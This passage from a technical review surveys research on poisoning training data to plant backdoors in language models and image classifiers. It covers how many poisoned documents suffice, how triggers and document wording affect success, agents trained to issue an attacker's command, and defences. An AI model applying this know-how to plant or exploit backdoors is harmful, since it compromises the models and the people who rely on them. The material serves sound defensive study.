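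In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the training corpus while keeping the inserted texts the same. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less from a given number of copies than models of the same size trained on 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies. Recall also depended on the prompt. After 16 copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but much less often if it contained only the name.

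*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with roughly 170 to 430 million parameters on multiple-choice questions about facts that occur naturally in Wikipedia. The models answered 26 to 33 percent of questions correctly when the fact appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and 79 to 89 percent when it appeared more often. A model therefore may or may not learn a fact that appears in 250 documents.

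Lu and Zhang found that training with 4-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit raised the number of exposures needed to learn a rare fact by about half on web text, while the overall prediction error on new text rose by only 2 percent. A defence could likewise slow the learning of rare facts with little effect on average accuracy, so developers would have to measure recall of rare facts separately.

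### Differences a learner could use

The two engineers' pages match in every respect, but real documents come with information about their source. If the true birthplace comes from a national archive and the false one from newly created anonymous sites, a developer can keep the true one and reject the false one by giving the archive more weight. This helps only with facts that trusted sources cover, and many rare facts appear only on obscure sites, where an attacker can also publish.

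Developers also cannot count on a model to use such information unaided. In experiments reported in *Believe It or Not* (2025), models absorbed false claims even though every training document opened with a notice that its content was false. The notices weakened the effect only for the most blatant falsehoods. Developers would have to act on information about the source themselves, by removing documents or reducing their weight in training.

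Backdoors also differ from rare facts. If a trigger never occurs in honest inputs, a learner loses no accuracy by ignoring it. The poisoned examples also contradict strong evidence, because marked spam has all the usual signs of spam and thousands of other emails show how to label it. Feldman's theorem gives no reason to memorise such exceptions. A learner could require more examples before letting one small feature override many others.

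How much harm such a rule does depends on how often small features should have this effect. In language they often should, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In email, a valid digital signature can show that a message that looks like fraud really came from a bank. An attacker can also choose a trigger that is rare but natural, which brings back the problem of the two engineers. The argument from rare cases is therefore strong for falsehoods about obscure subjects and weaker for artificial triggers.

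Facts and backdoors may also need different numbers of exposures. Wei and colleagues found that models learn less from a fixed number of copies of a fact as the corpus grows, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed for a backdoor barely changes. If both results hold for the same model, a model trained on a large enough corpus would fail to learn the fact but could still learn the backdoor, so the two would depend on at least slightly different abilities.

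The experiments are not directly comparable, though. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on larger corpora, and larger models memorise text from fewer copies, which could offset the dilution. A backdoor is also a single association that every poisoned document repeats, while the inserted biographies contain many separate details. A direct test would put matched sets of factual and backdoor documents into the same corpus and measure how many of each a model needs to learn the fact or the backdoor, keeping the model's size fixed as the corpus grows. If backdoors need fewer documents than facts, a developer could raise the number needed for a backdoor as far as the number needed for a fact without losing any rare facts.

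## Why a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough

Most earlier work on poisoned pre-training data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on larger corpora, and 0.1 percent of a larger corpus is more text to write and plant. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, regardless of corpus size.

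### Seventy-two pre-training runs

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, which makes eight combinations of model and data. For each combination they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

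Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after the trigger, because they could measure this behaviour during pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows only after the developer has trained the model to refuse them. The researchers measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to picking each token at random from 50 equally likely ones. They had each model continue 300 held-out pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50.

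The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. This more than 20-fold difference in the poisoned fraction had little effect on the outcome. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

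This result has two possible explanations. Either clean data hardly dilutes the poison, or it does dilute it but larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects cancel. The runs with half and double the usual data help to separate these explanations because they vary the amount of clean data fourfold while keeping the model the same. Attack success was similar across these runs too, which favours the first explanation, at least over that range.

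The experiment tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so it can't establish that the required number is exactly constant. If the threshold had risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, attacks would still have failed at 100 and succeeded at 250. The similar learning curves during training make such a slow increase less likely but don't rule it out. The experiment clearly rules out a threshold that grows in proportion to the data, since the largest model would then have needed thousands of documents.

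### Density, order and clean training

Full pre-training runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied the details by resuming training from published intermediate checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. In these experiments, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. At each training step, the model processes a group of examples, called a batch, and then adjusts its weights. The researchers varied the share of corrupted examples in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 percent) and how often a poisoned batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth).

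Across poison fractions from 0.1 to 5 percent, the attack success rate followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of each batch.

They also took Pythia from three points in its original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained it further on entirely poisoned batches at the same learning rate. Four batches, or about 4,100 examples, were enough for a high success rate each time. The model was no harder to poison at the last point than at the first, although it had trained on four times as much clean text.

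Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly. In a run poisoned near the end of training, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps that followed, so each additional drop took much longer than the one before. Backdoors that had all reached nearly 100 percent success faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues tested only three mixtures, too few to find a rule. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly stopped this while leaving much of the backdoor in place, which helps an attacker.

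### A hundredfold range in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a stronger test of dilution, because the amount of clean data can vary far more while the model stays the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack required. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch languages at least 80 percent of the time, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

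To describe this weak dependence, Souly and colleagues searched for simple formulas that fit their results. For both fine-tuned models, the formulas have the required number of poisoned examples growing roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the training set. By its formula, the Llama model would require only three or four more poisoned examples if the training set were a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas fit the same points, so the fit shows that the dependence is weak but doesn't establish its exact form.

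In the harmful-request experiments, the number of harmful requests the model was trained to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned examples. All the additional data were ordinary harmless instructions, which do not teach a model how to treat a harmful request. The experiments therefore show that unrelated data barely dilute the poison. They did not test whether a developer could raise the number of poisoned examples needed by adding many more examples of refusals.

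The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number needed for 80 percent success fell from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. The backdoor almost disappeared when all the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed, and the model hardly learned it when the poisoned examples came last, while the learning rate was shrinking towards zero. The fixed count holds for poison spread throughout training, which is also the most likely case for documents scraped from the web.

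### Harder behaviours need more poison

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately for a more complicated backdoor. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as an agent that runs commands for a user, and trained it to add a malicious command when a hidden condition was met. Each of the 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a run as successful if the agent issued the malicious command in at least 90 percent of the cases where the condition was met.

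No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half of the training set. Success was common from about 1,000 examples, and 22 of the 48 runs with 25 to 35 percent poison succeeded. An attack with a high count of poisoned examples can therefore succeed at a smaller share than one that fails because its count is too low.

This is weaker evidence than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold. Here it varied only fourfold, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data mostly rose together. The proportion of successful runs also rose with the poisoned share, from none of 18 below 15 percent to all four above 65 percent, with one clear dip in between. The threshold isn't sharp either. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached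 success rates between 23 and 99.7 percent, although their final training losses were almost identical.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors went off on at most 2 percent of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. The agent learned the malicious command from the poisoned examples, but it needed enough clean ones to learn when to leave it out.

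A third experiment shows that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pre-training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using clean data, and tested whether it would run an attacker's command. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts. With 250 poisoned documents, none of five agents ever ran the command. With 50,000, the smallest model ran it at least once on 0.6 percent of prompts, the middle one on 20.8 percent and the largest on 0.8 percent.

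Each of these figures comes from a single run. At a higher dose, three runs of the same 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. The experiment also combines two obstacles, a harder behaviour and a long stretch of clean training afterwards, and doesn't show how much each contributes.

| Planted behaviour | When the poison enters | Range of training data | Poisoned examples needed |
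|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pre-training | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 |
| Switch of language, GPT-3.5 Turbo (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| Additional malicious command (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | About 750 to 1,000 for 90% success |
| Attacker's command, tested after clean post-training (Hu and colleagues) | Pre-training | 15 to 100 billion tokens | More than 250; 50,000 gave 0.6 to 20.8% |

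The evidence that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough comes from attacks that teach simple behaviours: producing gibberish, switching language and complying with a request. The largest model Souly and colleagues pre-trained had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, which also train on much more text. In their main experiments, they measured the backdoor during or straight after pre-training, so the results do not show that it would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

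### Why clean data dilute the poison so little

Ordinary damage from poisoning does depend on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction of the pre-training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The increase in perplexity followed a power law in the poison fraction, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time.

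The difference makes sense given which examples affect each prediction. On ordinary text, clean and corrupted examples push the same predictions in different directions, so their proportions matter. But when a trigger never occurs in clean text, like the mark in the spam filter example, nearly all the direct evidence about what follows it is in the poisoned documents, however much clean text there is.

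*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) turns this idea into a bound for backdoors in classifiers. It assumes that each of k poisoned examples shifts the model's weights independently, by a limited amount that favours the attacker's label on average. The probability that the total shift is less than half of what one would expect is then at most

e^(−ck),

where c does not depend on the number of training examples N. The loss of clean accuracy, by contrast, grows in proportion to k/N. More poisoned examples make the attack more reliable, and more clean ones make it harder to notice.

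The conclusion that only the number of poisoned examples matters depends mostly on assuming that each one contributes independently and that clean examples never weaken the backdoor. Neither assumption fully holds in real training. Once a model has partly learned the backdoor, another poisoned example changes it less, and training on clean examples weakens the backdoor between one poisoned example and the next.

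If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, a backdoor should fade more between exposures in a larger corpus, because more clean text separates them. With 250 poisoned documents spread over 12 billion tokens, the 600-million-parameter model trained on about 48 million tokens between poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gap was about a billion tokens. If a backdoor faded in proportion to the clean text that followed, it would have faded far more between exposures in the larger model. But Souly and colleagues saw roughly logarithmic fading in Pythia, which is slow enough to be consistent with needing a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. In a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, the gap would be 52 billion tokens, and no experiment has tested whether the effects of 250 documents still accumulate across gaps that large.

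Souly and colleagues suggest a more specific mechanism, based on the effect of density. To learn the attack, a model may need a certain number of successive weight adjustments that involve poison. Ten poisoned examples spread over ten batches contribute to ten adjustments, but ten in one batch contribute to only one. Similar examples in the same batch pull the weights in nearly the same direction, and the optimiser takes only one step of limited length per batch. In a long pre-training run, 250 randomly scattered documents nearly all fall into different batches, so they still contribute to about 250 adjustments when the corpus is larger.

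If this is right, clean data could even help an attacker when the training set is small. Pallakonda and colleagues used batches of 32 and went through the data twice, so a thousand poisoned examples mixed with 795 clean ones gave about 110 weight adjustments, while the same thousand mixed with 3,181 clean ones gave about 260. Nearly every batch contained some poison in both cases. The extra clean data lowered the share of poison in each batch but more than doubled the number of adjustments that involved poison, and these two effects may have partly cancelled out. A test that varied the clean data while keeping the number of adjustments fixed would separate the two effects.

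The hypothesis is still unproven, and it can't be the whole explanation. The learning rate changes the number of poisoned documents required. Four fully poisoned batches were also enough for Pythia, which shows that a few adjustments can suffice if each is based on many poisoned documents.

### Trigger strength and poison fraction

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, look for the explanation in how networks learn features. They solve a small model exactly, in which two classes of inputs form Gaussian clouds. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves these inputs a distance α in the direction of the trigger, and gives them the other label. They treat α as the strength of the trigger and ask how strong it must be as π shrinks.

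The answer depends on whether the learner can adapt its features:

- With frozen features, the classifier is linear. Training tilts its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input lies a distance α further along that direction, so the trigger moves the output by an amount proportional to πα². Keeping this constant requires a strength that grows as π^(−1/2).
- With learned features, the classifier also contains a unit that squares one component of the input. Seddik and Seddik assume that training has pointed this unit at the trigger. Its weight is then proportional to πα², and it responds to a triggered input with α², so the effect is proportional to πα⁴. The strength only has to grow as π^(−1/4).

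Suppose the clean data grow 20-fold while the number of poisoned documents stays the same, so the poison fraction falls by a factor of 20. This is roughly the difference between the smallest and largest of Souly and colleagues' standard runs. To keep the same success rate, the attacker would need to make the trigger 4.5 times stronger if the features are frozen, but only 2.1 times stronger if the network learns them. In experiments based on handwritten digits, with 1 percent poison and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time with the learned feature and 15 percent without it.

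Feature learning therefore makes backdoors easier to plant, and Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the constant poison count. But their model predicts only that planting a backdoor gets easier, not that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every scale. If the trigger's strength stays fixed in Seddik and Seddik's formulas, dilution weakens the attack equally with and without feature learning. For classes far enough apart that clean accuracy is 93 percent, a 20-fold drop in the poison fraction cuts the attack's success rate from 90 percent to about 16 percent in both cases.

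Part of the gap comes from the model's assumptions that training data is unlimited and that training runs to completion. With unlimited data, the model can represent the fraction of data that is poisoned but not the number of poisoned examples. The experiments that support the model used poison fractions from 1 to 36 percent, at least 6,000 times the fraction in Souly and colleagues' largest run.

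A more important difference is the trigger. In a Gaussian cloud, every clean input has some random component in the trigger's direction, so giving weight to that direction causes errors on clean data, which counteract the poison. In both formulas, the strength the attacker needs falls as the clean data vary less along the trigger, and it approaches zero as that variation does, at any poison fraction. This limit resembles a string that clean text never contains, and it agrees with Manoj and Blum's result that backdoors exploit a model's spare capacity outside the honest data.

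In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion for linear models with many input dimensions. They prove that when these models minimise squared error, the most damaging trigger lies in the direction where clean data vary least. They also study an attacker who can make the trigger as strong as they like in the training data but not at deployment, where it might be a sticker of limited size on a road sign. As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success rises and then falls. A very strong trigger lets the model fit the poisoned labels with only a small weight on the trigger's direction, so a weaker trigger at deployment has little effect. ResNet-18, an image network, showed the same rise and fall with 5 percent poison.

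Their formula also implies that a stronger training trigger cannot fully offset dilution. When the poison fraction is small and the ratio of input dimensions to training examples stays fixed, the attacker's best training trigger strength grows as the inverse square root of the fraction. Even at this strength, the model's average weight on the trigger shrinks as the square root of the fraction. After a 20-fold dilution, the best training trigger is about 4.5 times stronger, but its influence on the model is about 4.5 times smaller. A text trigger is usually the same in training and at deployment, so this problem need not arise for language models.

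Together the two theories suggest a test that compares rare triggers with common ones. A trigger that clean text never contains should need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. A common word or everyday topic also appears in clean documents without the planted behaviour, and each of those documents is evidence against the backdoor, so the number needed should rise with the size of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found a constant number using triggers that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain, so their result may not extend to more natural triggers.

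### Comparing the counts with the theorems

The theorems on unavoidable error are stated in fractions, which seems to conflict with a fixed count. The lowest error that any learner can guarantee when a perfect classifier exists is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension and η the poison fraction. With k poisoned examples out of n, this becomes

dη = (d/n) · k.

If capacity grows in proportion to the data, d/n stays the same and the rate depends only on the poison count. Souly and colleagues' standard runs seem to fit this case, since they kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed, and the number of parameters can serve as a rough proxy for d.

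This calculation is heuristic and should carry little weight. The theorem covers worst-case tasks with two labels, not text generation, and nobody knows the effective capacity of a trained language model. For models this large, dη is also far above 1, so at most the way it scales could be informative.

The calculation also fails when the dataset grows but the model stays the same size. If n rises fourfold while d stays fixed, k has to rise fourfold to keep dη the same. In the Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, k would have to rise a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues found almost no increase in either case, so the worst-case rate cannot explain why the number of poisoned documents stays constant.

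Manoj and Blum's formula for backdoors has the opposite gap. It does not depend on the amount of honest data, which matches the experiments in which only the data grew. But the number of poisoned examples it gives rises with the VC dimension, a measure of a model's capacity, so a model with 20 times the capacity could need about 20 times as much poison. Because the formula is only an upper limit, the constant count across model sizes does not contradict it, but the theorem does not predict that result.

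These results are also consistent with the lower bounds, which describe the best possible learner, because ordinary training may do much worse. A better learner could tolerate more poisoned documents as its training data grows. Partition voting, for example, can tolerate about 20 times as many with 20 times as much data. The networks in these experiments gained almost no protection from additional clean data.

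### What kind of weakness the constant count suggests

Attacks needed a roughly constant number of poisoned documents in both pre-training and fine-tuning, across several model families and behaviours, so in the range tested so far this is not a weakness of one particular setup. Changing the learning rate or the order of the data changed the number needed, and some orders defeated the attack. But when the poisoned documents were spread throughout training, the number needed hardly depended on the amount of clean data.

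These experiments do not show that the weakness is unavoidable. They tested only neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the results can't be generalized to every learning algorithm. With partition voting, the number of poisoned examples that can be tolerated can rise as the dataset grows.

Choosing between the other two kinds is harder. If the weakness were a necessary consequence of accuracy, any language model as capable as today's would have to remain open to a fixed number of poisoned documents. There is some reason to expect this for planted falsehoods, because an accurate model must learn rare facts from only a few documents and could learn false ones the same way. That reason does not apply to artificial triggers, which a model can ignore without losing accuracy. For such triggers, the constant count best fits a weakness specific to the training method, because ordinary gradient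 training lets a few hundred consistent examples determine what the model does in a situation that no other example covers.

But to call the weakness method-specific, we also need a learner that resists poisoning and performs the same task equally well. Partition voting does not qualify because it makes language models far too weak. The classification stays provisional until someone trains a language model that is as capable as ordinary ones and takes more poisoned documents to compromise as its training corpus grows.

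## How results change with the training recipe, the model and the data

If an attack stops working when the developer adds data augmentation or retrains the whole network, it exploits a weakness specific to the training setup, which the developer can remove by changing the recipe. Image classifiers have the longest record of such cases because researchers tested many early attacks in setups that few developers would use.

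### Image attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-ran four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Two of them, feature collision and convex polytope, target a single unmodified image. Convex polytope is a variant of feature collision that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. The other two attacks plant backdoors.

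The researchers first rebuilt the setup in which each attack had originally succeeded, but ran 100 trials and chose the target, the classes and the pretrained network at random each time. Some earlier papers had run only 10 to 50 trials, and some of those used the same two classes every time. The attacks succeeded in 69 to 92 percent of trials in the rebuilt setups. The researchers then changed one detail at a time.

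Developers routinely choose several of these details without thinking of security. Random crops and flips cut the success rate of feature collision from 92 to 51 percent and of convex polytope from 88 to 19 percent. The original tests of both attacks used networks pretrained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Networks pretrained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice for image classifiers, were significantly harder to poison. The success rate of one of the backdoor attacks fell from 69 percent to as low as 18 percent against ResNet-18, which is more widely used than the network originally tested.

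Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat, and every attack weakened when the researchers limited the change to each pixel. Three of the attacks succeeded less than 20 percent of the time when the victim's network differed from the one the attacker had used to design the poison. Mirroring the target image reduced the success rate of the feature collision attack to 7 percent. This is a serious limitation because an attacker who wants a physical object misclassified rarely knows the exact photograph in advance.

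The size of the training set also affected attack success, but in no consistent direction. With poison fixed at 1 percent, the success rates of feature collision and convex polytope rose and fell as the training set grew. Their curves crossed, so which attack looks stronger can depend on how much data the experimenter used.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran all the attacks through the same two tests, both of which used data augmentation and poisoned 1 percent of the training images. In the first, the developer freezes a feature extractor pretrained on other data and trains only a final layer on 2,500 images. In the second, the developer trains a whole network from scratch on 50,000 images. They also added two newer attacks, bullseye polytope (a refinement of convex polytope) and the attack Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) designed in *Witches' Brew* for networks trained from scratch.

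| Attack | Rebuilt original setup | Frozen extractor, known to attacker | Frozen extractor, unknown to attacker | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not run | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
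| Geiping and colleagues | not run | not run | not run | 26% |

The first five attacks almost never succeeded against networks trained from scratch. Even without poison, a classifier with 90 percent accuracy puts an image into any particular wrong class about 1 percent of the time, so some of the few successes may be ordinary errors.

These attacks succeed less often against a network trained from scratch because it forms its own features and can learn to tell the poisoned image from the target. If the feature extractor is frozen, a poisoned image whose features are close to the target's stays close, and the final layer tends to give both the same label. But unfreezing the extractor doesn't always stop the attack. When the developer retrained every layer in the rebuilt setup for feature collision, the attack still succeeded 92 percent of the time, probably because 20 more passes over nearly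 the same data changed the features very little.

Training from scratch did not protect every data set either. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes than CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44 percent). The victim's network in those trials had the same design as the attacker's, whereas the CIFAR-10 figure averages over three designs.

### An attack designed for training from scratch

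Geiping and colleagues used a different mechanism, which does not require the network's features to stay fixed during training. Their poisoned images carry correct labels and small changes to the pixels. Training on these images moves the network's weights in roughly the same direction as training on a mislabelled copy of the target would. It therefore also moves the model towards the attacker's answer on the target, although the target never appears in the training set.

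The attacker in this experiment knows the design of the victim's network but not its starting weights, the order of the data or the random augmentation. The attacker builds the poisoned images to keep working after crops and flips. Changing about 1,300 images, or 0.1 percent of ImageNet, was enough to compromise a standard network trained from scratch. Preparing the attack took about as much computation as one pass over the training data, compared with about 8,900 passes for MetaPoison, an earlier attack on networks trained from scratch.

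So the near-zero results in the last column of the table came from attacks designed for other conditions. Augmentation and training from scratch stopped those attacks but left a weakness that another attack could exploit. Geiping and colleagues attribute it to gradient-based training in general, which would make it method-specific. The recipe still affects how easy the attack is. The best attack succeeded in 26 percent of trials against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 percent against a frozen extractor that the attacker knew.

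### Accuracy and smoothness

Some types of model may be safer than others. Gao and colleagues compared neural networks, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and found that the most accurate models tended to lose the most accuracy when an attacker added mislabelled copies of the target to the training data. They suggest this happens because the more accurate models fit their training data more closely, including the attacker's copies.

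Their results with dropout and a penalty on large values complicate this explanation. Both raised the network's clean accuracy, but under attack the network did worse than one trained without them. Discouraging overfitting in general therefore does not stop a model from fitting a few identical mislabelled examples. The comparison uses only one simple attack, which may work better on some of the models than on others.

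Granziol studied a more direct way to stop a model from bending to a few examples. In the kernel model, suppose m poisoned examples lie close together at a point ζ, all with the attacker's label y, and no clean example has much influence there. They shift the prediction on a triggered input x₀ by about

k(x₀, ζ) · y · m / (nλ + m),

where k is the similarity, equal to 1 for identical inputs, n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the usual penalty on large weights. If y is 1, nλ is 50 and the triggered input is nearly identical to the poison, 10 poisoned examples shift the prediction by 0.17, 50 shift it by 0.5 and 500 by 0.91. The first few have the most effect.

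The formula also shows that an incidental setting, λ, can determine whether the count or the fraction of poison matters. If λ stays fixed as the data set grows, the shift depends only on the fraction m/n. But a developer with more data might lower λ in proportion to 1/n, which keeps nλ constant, so only the count m matters.

Granziol then asks whether such an attack leaves a trace in the curvature of the model's error, meaning how sharply the error bends as the input changes. Let similarity fade with distance on a scale ℓ, following a Gaussian curve, and let r be the distance from the triggered input to the poison. The poison then adds a curvature of

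(r² / ℓ⁴) · (shift in the prediction)².

For the same shift in the prediction, a triggered input ten times closer to the poison has a hundredth of the curvature. The poison raises a hill in the prediction function, and an input that almost coincides with the poison sits on the flat top, where the prediction has changed completely but the slope is close to zero. The formula covers only the part of the curvature that comes from the slope. The rest disappears only if the prediction matches the label used to calculate the error, as it does for poisoned examples that the model has learned to fit.

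Neural networks seem to bring triggered inputs into this region by themselves. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent poison, the average features of the nine other classes lay between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the centre of the attacker's class. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8.

Granziol's defence penalises the slope of the error. In the kernel model, this works much like a larger ℓ, making the prediction vary more smoothly and allowing clean examples further away to outweigh the poison. A larger ℓ also flattens the remaining hill, so the penalty weakens the poison without making it easier to detect. However, the model also fits real fine detail less closely.

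Tests on CIFAR images with augmentation and 2 percent poison show how large that cost can be.

| Strength of penalty | Clean accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Clean accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 passes over the data, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was about 4 points lower than with the next strongest. Training for longer recovered those 4 points but also restored the backdoor. The strongest penalty with 450 passes gave almost the same result as the middle penalty with 90 passes. Both models are about 79 percent accurate, and the attack succeeds about 71 percent of the time. Longer training did help a little in another comparison, where the attack succeeded 82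 percent of the time and accuracy was 82.3 percent instead of 80.9 percent.

Augmentation alone did not stop Granziol's backdoor, although it had weakened all the attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that those earlier attacks relied on faint pixel patterns in correctly labelled images, which crops and flips disturb. Granziol's attack uses a visible mark and false labels, and the published code adds the mark after the crop and flip, so augmentation cannot damage it. When combined with the penalty, however, augmentation greatly increased the amount of poison the attacker needed.

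In these runs the code picks a new random 2 percent of images to poison on every pass, which also makes the attacker unusually strong. After 90 passes, about 84 percent of the images outside the attacker's class have carried the mark at least once. Someone who only contributes data could not change the poisoned images between passes. With a fixed set of poisoned images, which is closer to real data poisoning, the attack was slightly less successful.

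### Model size and the design of the poison

Hu and colleagues varied the size of the model without changing the amount of data. In their main experiment, the command-line agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were all pre-trained on the same 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1 percent, or about 500,000 documents, was poison.

They compared two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string that the attacker must place in something the agent will read. The other is ordinary text that occurs naturally in requests at the organisation under attack. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, and the rate for a single attempt. The first figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

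| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 32 attempts | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Ordinary text, one attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 32 attempts | 2.1% (0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| Rare string, one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

On average, larger models were easier to compromise with either trigger. Dilution cannot explain the trend, because all three sizes were trained on the same corpus with the same poison. But the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because results overlapped between sizes. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's most successful run on the smallest model beat its least successful run on the middle one. With the rare string, the same overlap occurred between the middle model and the largest. Larger models are also more competent agents, so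 part of the increase may come from their being better at producing any correct command, including the attacker's.

The gap between the triggers, 92.7 versus 10.5 percent, may come as much from the prompts used with them as from the triggers themselves. The prompts with ordinary text were requests to set something up, so the attacker's command could pass for a sensible response. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that might elicit the command on their own. The gap also doesn't show that common words make good triggers, since a phrase can be routine inside one company and rare on the web.

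Successes with the rare string were also concentrated on certain prompts. If every attempt had the same 1.8 percent chance of success, the agent would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on about 44 percent of prompts, but it did so on only 10.5 percent.

The wording of the poison mattered even more than the size of the model. Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents in two styles that taught the same association. With the ordinary-text trigger and the largest model, one style reached 92.7 percent and the other 3.2 percent. With the rare-string trigger, the weaker style essentially never worked on any model. An experimenter who tried only that style would have concluded that clean post-training removes such backdoors.

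Clean training made the stronger attack more effective. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, success averaged 30 percent right after pre-training and 92 percent after the first stage of clean fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning then barely changed the success rate. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Once the clean examples taught it that format, it could act on what it had learned from the poison. The poisoned agents performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks, and the unpoisoned agents never issued the attacker's command.

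### Models that keep learning

The order in which a model sees its data can determine whether an attack works. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned data first, the backdoor almost vanished. Order matters throughout continual learning, because the model trains on a sequence of data sets, called tasks, and an attacker has many chances to add poison.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask whether such a model can still approach the best possible performance as the number of tasks T grows. They consider attacks on overall performance, and learners that avoid forgetting by staying close to their previous weights. At each step the learner minimises

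error on the current task + ½ · (weighted squared distance from the previous weights),

and the developer may choose the weighting freely.

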